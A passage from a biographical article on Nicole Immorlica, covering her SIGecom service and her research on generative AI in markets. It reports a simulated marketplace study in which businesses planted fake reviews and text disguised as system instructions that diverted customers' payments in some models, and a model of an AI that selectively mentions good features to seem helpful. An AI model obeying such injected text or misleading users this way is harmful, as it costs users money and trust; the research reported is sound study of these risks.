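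The second meeting was about fairness in algorithms and the third about cryptocurrency and related technology. The winter meetings continued after Immorlica's term, and SIGecom scheduled the sixth for February 2026. Two younger researchers, Keegan Harris and Clayton Thomas, began replaying talks from EC online every Friday so that students could meet the authors during the year. Thomas joined the Microsoft group as a postdoc in 2023.

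### Recognition and impact

The officers had called impact their most important goal, and they pursued it largely by getting more recognition for work in the field. They created the post of awards chair for Éva Tardos, one of Immorlica's role models, who coordinated nominations for SIGecom's own prizes and those of the wider ACM. They also worked to get members' papers into the research highlights of the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. SIGecom's existing prizes were for a single paper or dissertation. In 2022 the officers added two for a person's work as a whole, the SIGecom Career Award for mid-career researchers and the SIGecom Lifetime Achievement Award for senior researchers.

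These steps made good work more visible, but they did not show that it had changed anything outside the field. By 2020 the officers had begun to track the long-term impact of EC papers, and they said they would report more broadly later. The next two letters give no results. In the last, the officers wrote that they were "especially proud" of how the community's research had shaped scholarship, policy and society, but they did not name an example.

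Outside assessments are scarce. Federico Echenique, an economist who stood for vice-chair in 2023, wrote in his candidate's statement that the community had grown under the outgoing officers and become more varied in its fields and people. He added that this growth brought challenges. Echenique had co-chaired the programme of EC'21 under them, so he knew their work well but was not a neutral judge.

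Feldman succeeded Immorlica as chair. She was the only candidate listed, and Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik School of Computer Science announced her election. She had also been an officer before Immorlica's term. Echenique became vice-chair. Lucier and Weinberg, two of Immorlica's co-authors on the paper about simple prices, ran against each other for secretary-treasurer, and Lucier won. The new officers kept much the same aims. Their *Letter from the SIGecom Executive Committee* lists interdisciplinary work, recognition of impact, community involvement and diversity.

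### Other service

From 2019 to 2021, while helping to run SIGecom, Immorlica was vice-chair of SIGACT, the ACM's group for her original field, the theory of algorithms and computation. She joined the council of the Game Theory Society in 2021. In 2022 she joined the board of the auctions and market design section of INFORMS, the main American society for operations research, which applies mathematics to business and logistics.

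Her editorial work has also spanned disciplines. In 2013 she became an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*, the journal SIGecom supports. She took the same role at *Operations Research* in 2018 and at the economics journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022. She has also sat on the programme committees that choose papers for the main conferences in theoretical computer science, and in 2018 she chaired the committee for SIGecom's dissertation award.

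She helped organise three semester-long research programmes. Two were at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, one on matching and online market design in 2019 and one on networks, from epidemics to misinformation, in 2022. The third, on the mathematics and computer science of market design, was at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute, also in Berkeley, in 2023. That year Cambridge University Press published *Online and Matching-Based Market Design*, a book she edited with Echenique and the computer scientist Vijay Vazirani.

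## Research and views on generative AI in markets

When generative AI came out, Immorlica had a "crisis of confidence" about the value of theory in her own work. In Huizinga and Immorlica's podcast, she said she responded by starting a data-based project, which was outside her background. She was shocked by how messy and noisy the data were and how hard it was to learn anything from them.

This renewed her belief in theory. She said that data describe only the past, while a model can describe a possible future and help people decide whether they want it. She disagreed with Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who argued in 2008 that abundant data had made theory unnecessary and that correlation was enough. Immorlica replied that working out what would happen under different conditions requires knowing what causes what.

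By November 2023, according to the dblp bibliography, Immorlica had written a paper with Keegan Harris, Lucier and Slivkins on generative AI and information design, the theory of how to influence people's decisions by choosing what to tell them. She therefore cannot have been away from theory for long.

### An experiment with office workers

Immorlica did not name her data project, but it was probably a workplace experiment she ran with three other economists and computer scientists. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which studied an AI tool built into the programs that office workers already used for email, meetings and writing. The six-month experiment randomly assigned access to the tool among 7,137 workers at 66 firms.

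In the second half of the experiment, 80% of the workers with access used the tool. They spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the amount of work people did or in their mix of tasks.

In an earlier version of the paper, based on 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues reported a larger saving of three hours a week on email, or 25%, among users. The average saving was 1.4 hours across everyone with access, including people who never used the tool. According to the abstract quoted in *AI and time allocation* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, users also seemed to finish documents moderately faster but spent about as much time in meetings as before. Unlike answering email faster, shortening a meeting requires colleagues' agreement.

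Microsoft makes the tool and employed three of the paper's four authors, including Immorlica. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the results simply reflect which workers were keen on AI. The journal *AER: Insights* has accepted the paper. Immorlica also lists a 2025 field experiment on how generative AI affects which jobs freelancers want and how they bid for them.

### AI with its own objective

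In *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins argued that it is sometimes more useful to treat generative AI as an economic agent than as a tool. An economic agent chooses actions to further its own objective, given what it knows. Economists have usually modelled AI as a tool that lowers costs or gives people better information.

Their main example is a virtual consultant. Like a human consultant, it has knowledge, which comes from its training and the user's prompts, and it can choose among many possible answers. It also has an objective, which comes from its training and may differ from the user's. Unlike a human consultant, it typically sees only its conversation with the user, and the user makes the final decision. For a single user, the payoffs are

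user: *u*(*a*, *ω*) − *c*(*τ*)  
AI: *v*(*τ*, *ω*).

Here *a* is the user's action, *ω* is the relevant facts, *τ* is the transcript of the conversation, and *c* is what the conversation costs the user. The AI's payoff does not include *a*, so it depends on the advice, not on what the user does with it.

A tool that only reduces effort is a special case of this model, and even such a tool can do harm. Suppose a professor writes a reference for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. The effort of writing a glowing letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one, but the employer wants only strong students. In equilibrium, the employer hires two thirds of the students with glowing letters, so the professor gains nothing by writing one for a typical student (6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0).

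If AI cuts the effort of writing a glowing letter to 1, professors would write one for every typical student unless the letters became less effective. The employer then hires only one in six students with glowing letters, and the professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. Glowing letters were useful to honest professors partly because they took effort to write.

An AI with its own objective causes a different problem. Suppose a shopper is considering a product with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. Buying it is worth 2 to the shopper if both features are good and −1 otherwise, while a safe alternative is worth 0. The AI knows both features but can mention only one. It never lies, and its training rewards it for advice that seems helpful at the time. News of a good feature seems helpful because, taken at face value, it makes the product worth 1/2 on average. News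 of a bad feature only confirms that the shopper should choose the alternative.

The AI therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one, which happens in three of the four possible cases. Both features are good in only one of those three, so the product is worth (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0 on average. The advice is worthless, even to a shopper who understands exactly how the AI behaves. A simple tool that always reported the first feature would be worth 1/4 to the shopper.

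Users may also mislead the AI. In another example, a user wants a funny email from an AI whose designers have steered it away from humour. The user exaggerates the request to compensate, and gets an email that is mediocre in both humour and professionalism. If the user had asked for less humour than they wanted, the AI would have written a fully professional email with some humour, which they would have liked better.

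### Cheaper AI and the people who make content

The older way of modelling AI, as a technology that lowers costs, is still useful for some questions. Ali, Immorlica and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flattening Supply Chains* to study when consumers stop buying content from an intermediary and make their own. They found that consumers bypass the intermediary when production costs are too high or too low.

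Immorlica used music to explain the idea to Huizinga. A song usually passes through composers, performers and sound engineers before it reaches a listener, who can now instead ask an AI for a song about her cat. When AI is very expensive, nobody uses it. As it gets cheaper, it first helps professionals make better and more personal work at lower cost. Once it is extremely cheap, listeners make their own songs and drive the professionals out of the market.

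She listed three possible losses. AI could stop improving if people no longer made new work for it to learn from. Making a separate song for each listener could cost more overall than sharing one song among many. People would also have less culture in common. The paper's abstract describes a model of costs, quality and fees, so it does not by itself establish how serious the first and third losses would be.

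### Agents for buyers and sellers

In the same interview, Immorlica described a personal AI that works like a butler. On a day of back-to-back meetings, it would notice that she had no time for lunch, order a suitable sandwich from a restaurant's AI, and arrange delivery with another company's AI.

She and nine Microsoft colleagues developed this idea the following year in *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025). They described a market in which consumers have assistant agents and businesses have service agents, and argued that the largest economic effect of generative AI will come from making it easier for consumers and businesses to communicate. For example, someone who wants a new tax adviser may stay with the old one to avoid explaining their finances again. An assistant agent could explain those finances to any number of advisers.

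At the time, few public products worked this way. Amazon's Rufus and similar service agents talked to human customers on one company's site. General-purpose assistants mostly clicked through websites designed for people, so they could ask only for what they could enter in the web forms. A caterer's form, for instance, may have no place for an unusual request.

Immorlica and her co-authors distinguished between unscripted communication, in which agents can discuss anything, and unrestricted communication, in which they can deal with anyone. Better technology makes the first possible, but the second depends on who controls the market. A few large companies could run "agentic walled gardens", closed platforms on which agents deal only with approved partners. These could screen out fraud and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but their owners could also charge high fees and shut out competitors.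 The alternative is an open "web of agents", which any agent could join, as any website can join the World Wide Web. It would need common standards and reliable ways for agents to find and trust one another.

They also expected advertising to change. An assistant can consider far more businesses than a person can, so human attention would matter less, and reliable customer feedback would become more valuable. Assistants could also make payments too small to be worth a person's trouble, such as paying a newspaper for only the parts of a story that the reader doesn't already know.

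These are predictions, and the paper has no data to test them. Immorlica and her coauthors named Microsoft, their employer, among the companies well placed to extend their existing marketplaces to AI agents. They did not say that either kind of market was certain to win.

### Testing agents in a simulated market

Microsoft researchers then built a market of this kind to see how AI agents would behave in it, and released it as open-source software in October 2025 (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Immorlica was one of the paper's 24 authors, listed as a contributor rather than a core contributor.

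In the larger version, 100 assistant agents shopped among 300 service agents representing either Mexican restaurants or contractors. All the customers and businesses were invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistants could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Customers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and at nothing otherwise. The researchers told the assistants to maximise this value minus the price paid.

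They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several smaller open models. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results may not hold for current agents.

With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than a shopper who knew nothing about the extras and chose the cheapest business with the right menu. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents therefore communicated well enough to find good deals when the search returned good matches.

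The AI models performed worse with longer lists of search results. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. In a real market, this would reward businesses for responding quickly rather than for offering better quality or prices.

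Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews, or text disguised as instructions from the system. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two of the smaller models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

### Do language models have preferences?

These results are relevant to an objection to treating AI as an economic agent. Economists normally assume that an agent's choices are consistent enough to reveal what it is trying to achieve, but a language model's choices may depend too much on the wording or order of its options to meet that standard.

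Immorlica and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2024. They wrote that their argument needs only a "semblance" of common-sense reasoning, and that training makes an AI act "as though" it were maximising some implicit preferences. They also cited research in which language models simulated people in economic experiments and played strategic games such as *Diplomacy*.

The marketplace results support this reply only in part. The assistants took the first offer regularly enough that an economist could include the habit in a model, perhaps as a strong preference for finishing quickly. However, they had instructions to maximise the customer's gain, and an assistant that did so reliably would not lose so much from a longer list of businesses, because it could ignore the extra ones. The disguised instructions are a bigger problem for the theory, because a few lines of text from a stranger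 could change what some agents were trying to do.

Economists can still model such systems as agents, but they need to measure each system's objective rather than assume it matches its instructions. This matters more when an agent can spend money, as in the simulated market, than when it can only give advice, as in the 2024 model.

### When better search makes a market worse

AI agents could also change the information that markets gain from their customers. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) studied this with a mathematical model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*. They first released the work in March 2026 as *Agentic Markets: Equilibrium Effects of Improving Consumer Search*, and presented a version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

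In the model, customers arrive one after another and can pay to check whether a business suits them before they buy. They rely on earlier customers' results to decide which businesses to check. In the simplest case, a business is worth checking if

(value × quality) − price − (cost of a check ÷ chance that it suits the customer)

is positive. Quality here is the chance that a business that passes the check turns out to be satisfactory.

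Suppose a suitable caterer is worth 10 to every customer, charges 4 and always does good work, and a check costs 1. If customers think the caterer suits half of them, the formula gives 10 − 4 − 1/0.5 = 4, so they check. After a run of bad luck, they might think it suits only a tenth of them. The formula then gives 10 − 4 − 1/0.1 = −4, so they stop checking and never find out that the caterer is better than it seems. If an AI agent reduces the cost of a check to 0.25, the result is 3.5 even with that low estimate, so customers keep checking and can correct their mistake.

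Lucier and colleagues proved that, at fixed prices, easier search never makes customers worse off in the long run, but more thorough search can. An agent might ask about both a caterer's free dates and its vegan menu. If the platform records only that the caterer failed the inspection, later customers can't tell which requirement it failed. A caterer that is right for many people may then look unsuitable and lose its chance to recover. In the case the researchers analysed, more thorough search does not cause this problem if the platform records the result of each check separately.

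They also simulated 15 businesses and 5,000 customers. When agents checked all five requirements before buying, an average of 13.3 businesses stayed in consideration if the platform recorded the result of each check, compared with 6.7 if it recorded only the overall outcome. Simulated customers still gained from more thorough search under both systems, so the harm is not inevitable.

Detailed records are not enough to protect customers when businesses can change their prices. Thorough checks leave each customer with fewer suitable businesses, which then face less competition and can charge more. The model also assumes that feedback is honest and that agents serve their users faithfully, though the agents in the simulated marketplace did not always do so.

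In a talk on agentic markets, Immorlica considered what happens if businesses can pay part of the cost of being checked. In the equilibrium she described, the weakest businesses pay nothing and nobody checks them. Among the rest, better businesses pay more, up to the full cost, so customers can use the payments to decide which businesses to check first. Businesses could then compete for customers through these payments, rather than competing for human attention through advertising.

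### Redesigning work around AI

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), Immorlica and seven Microsoft colleagues divided the adoption of AI in the wider economy into three stages. In augmentation, AI helps with a task, for example by summarising product reviews for a shopper. In automation, it does the whole task, such as reordering groceries. In reconstruction, people redesign the entire activity around AI, so that a personal agent continually looks for what its user needs and negotiates with businesses' agents.

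They expect the largest gains from reconstruction, which they compare to the electrification of factories. Replacing steam engines with electric motors helped only modestly at first, but productivity rose sharply once owners rearranged their factories to take advantage of electricity.

Immorlica and her coauthors identified four obstacles to adopting AI agents. People need to trust agents and know who is responsible when agents make mistakes. Many companies' data are not in a form that agents can use reliably. Most procedures are still designed for a person who reads screens and fills in forms. Finally, established companies can afford to rebuild their systems but have little reason to disrupt their own business, while newer companies have more reason to rebuild but less money.

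They warned that, without deliberate choices, large platforms will probably build walled gardens that lock in users and preserve their market power. They recommended experimenting with open systems before that happens. In *The Evolution of Digital Search*, Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) also called for open, transparent and competitive systems.

The 2026 account of the three stages relies on examples and historical comparison, which can't establish that organisation is a bigger obstacle than the models' ability. The workplace experiment fits the argument, since the AI tool saved time on email but did not change the mix of people's work. The simulated marketplace is evidence against it, because the 2025 agents made serious mistakes even in a market designed for them.

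### Her own views on AI and regulation

The group papers present positions that Immorlica shares with her coauthors. The best source for her own views is her December 2024 interview with Huizinga, which took place before most of these papers appeared.

Huizinga asked what could go wrong with systems designed to shape behaviour. Immorlica replied that she wants to give people useful information and choices so that they can pursue their own goals. She accepted that people make mistakes and that designers can help them avoid some. But she cautioned against going too far, because people know things about themselves that no outside authority can know.

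She likewise said that any legal app should be allowed to exist and that the market should decide which ones survive. She thought more regulation might be justified if it gave people tools to control their own use, but called banning particular apps "too paternalistic".

She saw a stronger case for rules when one person's choices harm another. Ideally, people would pay for the harm they cause, as bidders do in a well-designed auction, but she acknowledged this is hard to arrange in complex online systems. She also hoped regulation would deal with people who use the technology to benefit themselves at others' expense.

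She was more worried about the companies that make AI. Their objectives may differ from those of their users, and she said her research had shown that this conflict of interest can lead to poor results for both sides. Her 2024 paper with Lucier and Slivkins is also about this conflict.

Immorlica declined to say whether it would be good or bad for consumers to bypass human producers of creative work. She said society could do nothing, make AI artificially expensive with something like a minimum wage, or encourage the shared experience of listening to the same music. "I think this is for policymakers," she said. She worried more about people who make art for a living than about artists whose work hangs in museums. But she expected workers to move towards things that only humans can provide, as they had after earlier technological changes.

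Immorlica was hopeful about personal agents, which she expected soon. She thought they could take power from large platforms and give individuals more control over their data. She did not assume the result would be better than today's internet, and said researchers still had to work out how such markets would function and who would pay for them. She hoped society would see the "half-full side" of the technology and use it well.
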